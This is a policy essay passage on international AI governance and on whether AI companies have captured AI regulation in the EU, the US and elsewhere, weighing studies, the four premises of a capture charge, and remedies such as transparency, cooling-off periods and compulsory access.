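China had binding rules on generative AI before the EU's AI Act became law. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments arranged by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangers and be more open about them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so Western companies have had little part in shaping these rules and commitments. The commitments weaken the argument that strict Western rules would leave Chinese developers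 with no safety obligations, though people outside China can't easily check whether the companies keep their promises.

The Hiroshima process involves the frontier companies most directly. Through it, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the code. Thirteen companies had helped with the pilot and promised to complete the questionnaire, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta, xAI and Mistral were not among them. The answers are public and comparable, which is an improvement on the White House pledges, but companies describe their own practices and no inspector checks them.

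There is much less evidence about the companies' influence in Asia than in Brussels, where campaigners have obtained many of their documents. A founding membership or a meeting with a prime minister shows that a company had access, but establishing influence would require comparing drafts of the rules with what the companies asked for.

### Does a common standard raise or lower the level?

Suppose a developer sells one model in three countries and earns $50 million in each. One country requires outside tests for six dangers, another for three, and the third for none. Each test costs $2 million.

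The developer runs all six tests for $12 million, and people in all three countries get a model that has passed them. If the developer left the strict country, it would save the $6 million that the three extra tests cost but lose $50 million in earnings, so its threat to leave would not be credible. If it earned only $4 million there, leaving would make sense, which is why exit threats work better against small countries than against the EU.

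Suppose the three governments agree on a common standard of four tests, which raises the requirement in two countries and lowers it in the third. The developer had been running six tests for everyone, so people in all three countries now get a less thoroughly tested model. If it had instead been selling a separate, untested version in the lenient country, people there would gain from the agreement.

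Recognizing another country's approvals can have the same effect. If the strict country accepts the middle country's approval, the developer needs only three tests. If it accepts only approvals based on all six tests, nobody loses any protection and the developer still avoids doing the work twice.

A common minimum that each country may exceed would avoid most of the danger. Companies could object that this isn't a common standard, and that a hundred countries each adding one test would delay releases and keep safety staff busy with paperwork. That worry is reasonable, but governments can address much of it by agreeing on how to run tests and report results. Each country could then decide how many tests to require and what counts as passing.

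The example also assumes that the strict country enforces its rule. Four required tests that officials check may protect people more than six that nobody checks. A weaker common standard could be worth accepting if it came with inspectors the countries couldn't afford on their own.

### Proposals for an international monitoring body

After the American midterm elections in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping a weakened Trump would be less of an obstacle. According to a report summarised by Uuk, Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, thought working with Congress was an opportunity but would take time.

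Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and in their open letter, Pour Demain and its partners asked EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to monitor the financial system. The Financial Stability Board makes recommendations and tracks whether countries follow them, but can't enforce them. A similar board for AI could collect incident reports and warn governments about problems that appear in several countries. To inspect a developer, it would need a treaty or the help of a public authority with its own legal powers, such as the Commission under the AI Act.

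On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency could examine systems, require audits and restrict how companies used them. Two days later Altman made his remark about leaving Europe. The two positions are compatible, because he wanted strict rules for future systems and lighter ones for those already on sale. But it is easier for a company to support an agency that may never exist than to accept duties in a bill that Parliament will vote on within weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also called for a body that would monitor dangerous projects.

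The companies' more recent commitments are weaker. In the Paris Call, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral agreed only to explore a new mechanism for cooperation. None of these statements commits a company to supporting Canada's board or giving it information. A company that wanted such a body to succeed could promise now to send it the same incident reports it must already send the EU.

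## Regulatory capture: what it means and whether the evidence shows it

Critics of the Code of Practice, the EU's AI standards and the American state laws often accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. People use the term for several different things, so whether the charge is true depends partly on the definition.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler started the modern debate in 1971. He concluded that an industry generally acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Stigler was thinking largely of rules that protect existing firms, such as licences that keep newcomers out of a trade.

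The economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished two meanings of regulatory capture in a 2006 review of the research. In the narrow sense, capture happens when regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. In the broad sense, it happens whenever a special interest affects what the state does. The second meaning isn't much use as an accusation, because it would cover a charity that persuades a minister to ban a dangerous toy.

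Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use a stricter definition in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They say an industry has captured regulation when its deliberate actions repeatedly turn that regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. They separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, in which the rule still does some good but less than it should.

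*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on this work to define regulatory capture as industry influence that results in a policy outcome against the public interest. Both conditions must hold, so a bad law that no company asked for does not count, and neither does a good law that a company lobbied for. Capture can result from lawful lobbying as well as from bribery.

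Suppose a draft rule makes companies repeat a safety test every month, and a company tells officials that the test takes six weeks. If that is true, the company has supplied expertise, and officials should change the rule regardless of who told them. If the company says that monthly tests cost too much and asks for yearly ones, that is lawful advocacy. If officials agree because of what the company said, it has influence. That influence becomes capture only if yearly testing serves the public worse than the alternatives.

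A company can do several of these things in a single letter. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful information with points that suited their employer.

### Do companies want weak rules or strict ones?

People who accuse AI companies of capture may mean either that the companies weaken rules or that they welcome strict rules because these keep rivals out.

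The second accusation is closer to Stigler's. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.2% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million pays half. If the start-up leaves the market, the extra money the large company earns from customers may exceed what it spent on compliance.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies an old theory about "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and the bans brought bootleggers customers. The institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Dickinson, a law professor, argues more generally that rules written for one technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. Following the economist Mancur Olson, he reasons that these companies have a lot to gain from shaping the details, while each member of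 the public has too little at stake to pay attention. Theory and historical parallels can show that the danger is real, but not how often capture has happened with AI.

The best-known example of this theory is from May 2023, when Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing could have protected OpenAI from competitors. But Altman also told the senators that a new law shouldn't stop smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047.

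A rule can also come to favour large companies without anyone planning it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover far more ordinary models in a few years, and eventually smaller firms that can't afford to comply. California and New York reduce this problem by also setting a high revenue threshold, and the European Commission can raise its threshold.

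The two charges predict different behaviour:

| What to look at | If companies want weaker rules | If they want rules that keep rivals out |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of compliance | They try to cut them for everyone | They accept or even increase costs that small firms can't bear |
| Exemptions for small firms | They support them or don't care | They oppose them |
| Private lobbying | They ask for less regulation than they support in public | They ask for at least as much |
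| After the rule takes effect | Small rivals carry on much as before | Small rivals leave the market or sell themselves to larger ones |

Most of the record fits the first charge better. The companies tried to narrow the AI Act's duties, and one of the cuts to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold, which spared medium-sized developers. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

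Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of the three experts doubted it was happening. One thought AI companies had no reason to protect a market they hadn't yet managed to profit from. That argument was reasonable in early 2024 but is much weaker now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about frontier developers, but it doesn't apply to the much smaller firms that build products on their models.

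In a milder version of the second charge, a company asks the state to require practices the company already follows. The former staffer said this is attractive because the company avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 partly fits this description, although that law does little to keep out start-ups.

### Four premises

A critic who claims that companies captured an AI rule has to show that the companies had privileged access to the people who wrote it, that the rule moved towards what the companies asked for, that their access or pressure caused the move, and that the result harms the public. If any of these is false, the companies did not capture that rule, although they may still have behaved badly.

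### Did the companies have privileged access?

The easiest premise to support is that companies had more access than other groups. The provider workshops for the Code of Practice and the Commission's meeting logs both show this. In Washington, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a Public Citizen count that Wei and colleagues cite.

Wei and colleagues also interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly American, in January and February 2024 to find out which kinds of access mattered. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Only one expert mentioned companies deliberately delaying procedures.

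These figures show what the experts worried about, but don't measure how much influence each channel had. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random, and showed them a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They also didn't interview anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. That made it easier for people to speak freely, but excluded those who know most about what the companies were trying to do.

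Regulators have good reason to ask companies many questions, because the companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack. Defenders of privileged access usually cite this gap, but it doesn't justify letting companies answer in private.

Some recent evidence complicates the defence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to American federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. It used language models to extract each comment's citations. After adjusting for length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did.

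So companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with research, at least in public comments, which counts against one popular theory of capture. It also weakens the argument that companies should get special access because they bring evidence. Tran and colleagues couldn't see what companies told officials in meetings, and a company describing its own unpublished test may have nothing to cite. They also don't know whether the comments changed any regulator's mind. Many of the requests haven't led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments.

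Companies also reply that NGOs and their funders lobby. They do, and some are well funded. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million. Of the 38 organisations that cited their own work most in the comments Tran and colleagues studied, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, defines capture to include capture by special interests outside the regulated industry.

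A foundation that wants stricter rules can be wrong, and it can draw policymakers' attention to one danger and away from others. But it usually doesn't save money when a rule changes, and it can't withhold a model that the government wants to test. The fairest approach is to apply the same four premises to everyone. Civil society groups, for example, got fundamental rights back into the Code, but they had worse access than the companies, and few people would say the result harmed the public.

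### Did the rules move towards the companies' requests?

Some AI rules were clearly weakened or delayed. California cut back SB 53, its frontier AI bill, in ways the bill's opponents wanted. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lost its checks on third-party data, and the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

The companies reply that they also lost on important issues. The AI Act has a separate tier for the most capable models, despite Google's opposition, and the Code requires outside evaluation, which providers had wanted to limit or avoid. These losses are good evidence against the claim that companies wrote the rules, but weaker evidence against capture in general, because a company may gladly lose on several issues if it wins on the one that matters most to it.

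Comparing drafts can also overstate companies' influence if the first draft left room for bargaining. Suppose drafters want companies to keep records for six years but write ten into the first draft because they expect to bargain. The companies ask for two, and the final text requires six. A comparison of drafts would show the companies getting half the reduction they asked for, even though the drafters had wanted six years from the start.

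It is just as easy to miss influence that did occur. If companies persuade officials early on that an idea is impractical, no draft will contain it, and comparing drafts will show no change. This is why researchers worry so much about agenda-setting. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the period before officials have drafted anything may be the most important.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe one way this could happen. They argue that companies use safety and privacy techniques partly to shape the law. Some techniques may help a company avoid an existing rule. When the EU consulted on the AI Act, for example, Google recommended prioritising technologies that protect privacy. It added that these technologies would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's data requirements or to give authorities direct access to datasets.

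Other techniques may affect rules that governments haven't written yet. In 2023 OpenAI urged the American government to help improve what it called "nascent" methods for evaluating models. A year later Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the youth of this science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If officials accept this, the companies' voluntary tests become the main form of oversight in the meantime. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the government had let industry expertise lead its AI policy, and that much of the industry then fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047.

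Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. Encryption, for example, can keep messages private and also spare a company from having to hand them over. Their argument is conceptual, so it can't show how often companies have this purpose or whether they achieve it. Evaluation was an immature science in 2024, and a rule requiring a bad test could have done harm. One way to tell honest caution from delay is to ask the company what a test would have to achieve before the law should require it. A company that can't answer, or that changes its answer when the science improves, deserves less trust the next time.

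### Did access or pressure cause the change?

The charge of capture is usually weakest in showing that a group's influence caused the rule. Carpenter has warned that a rule's agreement with one group's wishes isn't enough to establish capture, and Tran and colleagues repeat the point. Officials may have already wanted the same thing, or someone else may have persuaded them. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules is an example, because the standards were late and several governments also wanted more time.

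The best evidence that companies influenced a rule comes from officials who explain their own decisions. The Code's drafters credited one change partly to providers, and a California committee recorded that legislators had cut back SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Without such a statement, a critic can look for a request that only one company made, or for a change soon after a private meeting, and check whether similar provisions that the company didn't care about stayed the same.

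Even official statements are uncertain evidence of influence, since an agency may discuss a company's letter at length without taking its advice. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. The study suggests that agencies mention comments partly to protect their rules in court.

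Two studies of AI policy show how hard it is to establish a cause. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

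Her best example concerns the first idea. Altman testified that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems couldn't do this. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

This shows that senators used the same language as the industry, but they may not have learned it from the witnesses. Politicians have talked about technology and American leadership for decades, and Leach has no record of what these senators believed beforehand. The largest claim about AI's benefits, that success would be worth $14 quadrillion or more, came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has called for a pause in AI development. Leach also coded the testimony alone, and counts 21 witnesses in one place and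 16 in another, ten of them from industry. Congress passed no law on frontier safety, so the hearings can't show that these ideas changed one, although the ideas may help explain why none passed.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of them, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the first three AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Two people labelled each article using a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, and the study counted 249 instances.

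That number is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem. Before the two labellers discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected but only 3% of those from Reuters, so the result depends heavily on the source of the articles. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a product or disregarding copyright law, can be bad behaviour without being capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which goes well beyond what a count of news reports can support.

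Companies also point out that they disagree with one another, for example over SB 1047 and over whether to sign the Code. It is hard to see how "the industry" could capture a rule when its members want different rules.

The companies' disagreements show that they are not a single bloc, but one company or group of companies can still capture a rule while others object. Disagreement also makes influence easier to detect. A change that every company asked for may simply have been sensible, but if two companies ask for opposite things and the text follows the one with better access, there is more reason to suspect influence. On some questions, such as whether one federal law would be better than many state ones, the companies hardly disagree.

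### Did the public lose by it?

A company can influence a rule without harming anyone, so the last premise matters as much as the others. It is also the hardest to settle through research, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than 7.

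Some people's views on regulatory capture follow from their politics. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, argue that AI governance must confront capitalist interests rather than accommodate them. On that view, almost any compromise with a company looks like a loss. Dickinson thinks general laws on fraud, injury and contracts can already deal with most new technologies, so for him a weaker AI law may well be an improvement.

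One way to reduce this problem is to judge a change by the law's own aims. The AI Act is meant to promote the use of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Judged by those aims, delaying the high-risk rules weakens protection against biased software but helps small companies that would have had to comply without standards. Removing the Code's checks on third-party data is harder to defend, because it left authors less protected and mainly benefited companies that wanted less paperwork.

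Whether the Code shows capture also depends on what it is compared with. It is weaker than some of its drafts but much stronger than no Code. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this could be weak capture at most. The distinction matters because the remedy for strong capture may be to repeal the rule, and repealing the Code would give the companies even more freedom.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The interviews took place before SB 53, the RAISE Act or any federal attempt at preemption, so they can't show whether companies captured policy later.

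### Publishing meetings and drafts

Openness works best against private persuasion. If drafters publish who asked for each change, what reason they gave and who objected, outsiders can check the second and third premises. The Code's drafters explained some changes, but nobody published the minutes of the provider workshops.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. A list of meetings changes little if nobody has time to read it, and lobbyists can move their conversations to dinners. Companies may also be less frank if competitors will read the minutes. Officials could remove genuine trade secrets and still publish the wording a company proposed, which is usually what the public most needs to see.

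### Funding other participants

Funding consumer groups, unions and independent researchers addresses unequal access. It would help most while officials are still deciding what the problem is. It does less if the recipients can't vote, as on the EU's AI standards committee, or if they hear about a meeting only after the important decisions have been made.

Whoever funds groups to take part in rule-making also gains influence. A government may prefer polite critics, and a private foundation may prefer those who share its view of AI. Birhane and colleagues list five charitable funders of their laboratory, which lets readers judge for themselves. Several independent sources of funding would be better than one, and groups that take part should disclose their donors as companies disclose their lobbying. More participants may also slow the work down, which is a problem when models change every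 few months.

### Technical staff inside government

A regulator with its own engineers can check a company's claim that a test takes six weeks. Technical expertise of this kind is probably the best protection against a company that controls the information, and it makes every other remedy work better because someone has to understand the documents that companies hand over. Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise in both government and civil society, and one of their interviewees also wanted public investment in computing.

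Hiring technical experts into government has limits, though. Governments often have to recruit them from the companies, and they may bring their former employers' assumptions with them. The former congressional staffer thought that technical advisers made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The advisers may be preventing mistakes, or they may share the industry's view of what is reasonable. A British expert also warned that treating political questions as technical ones excludes groups with a stake in the answer.

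### Cooling-off periods

A waiting period before officials can join a company makes them less tempted to please a future employer. Demand for such officials will probably grow. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected the people who wrote the first AI rules to be highly sought after. Another said that government ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

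Longer bans make recruiting harder, so it makes sense to vary the length with the job. An official who decided whether to fine a company could wait a year or two before working for it, while a junior tester might wait a few months on full pay. A ban on lobbying former colleagues restricts a recruit much less than a ban on taking the job, so it can last longer.

None of this affects people moving in the other direction, or officials who may defer to a famous chief executive out of admiration, without wanting a job. Many of the experts thought there was no good targeted remedy for this kind of deference.

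### Compulsory access

The EU has a legal right to examine models and documents, and Britain doesn't. Such a right removes a company's power to punish a regulator by withdrawing cooperation. It would do little about a company that wins by argument or by having the only engineers in the discussion, and it will also be of little use to an agency without enough staff.

Birhane and colleagues recommend learning from tobacco control, where researchers have called for a proper separation of public and private interests and binding rules on officials' dealings with the industry. Such rules would transfer well to AI, but a nearly complete separation would not, because governments need information about unreleased models, whereas they can manage without a cigarette company's advice. Compulsory access could make a partial separation possible, since officials could get that information without giving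 companies a say in how the rules are worded.

### Moving the decisions elsewhere

Ball and Dickinson would give a central regulator a smaller role, so that there is less to capture. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Companies that chose to take part would gain protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Competition between the bodies might encourage better methods of oversight, but it might also reward the least demanding body, because companies would choose their own overseers. Ball acknowledges this danger and tries to guard against it.

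Dickinson would rely on courts and general law. Critics of the industry tend to overlook an advantage of this approach, which is that a judge hears both sides, doesn't need the company's help with the next case, and can make the company pay for the damage. Liability was among the parts of SB 1047 that companies resisted hardest, which suggests that they don't see it as lenient. But courts usually act only after somebody has been hurt, and the victim has to prove what went wrong inside a company that holds most of the evidence. Published safety frameworks and incident reports would make that easier to prove, so Dickinson's approach would work better with some of the AI-specific rules he would prefer to avoid.
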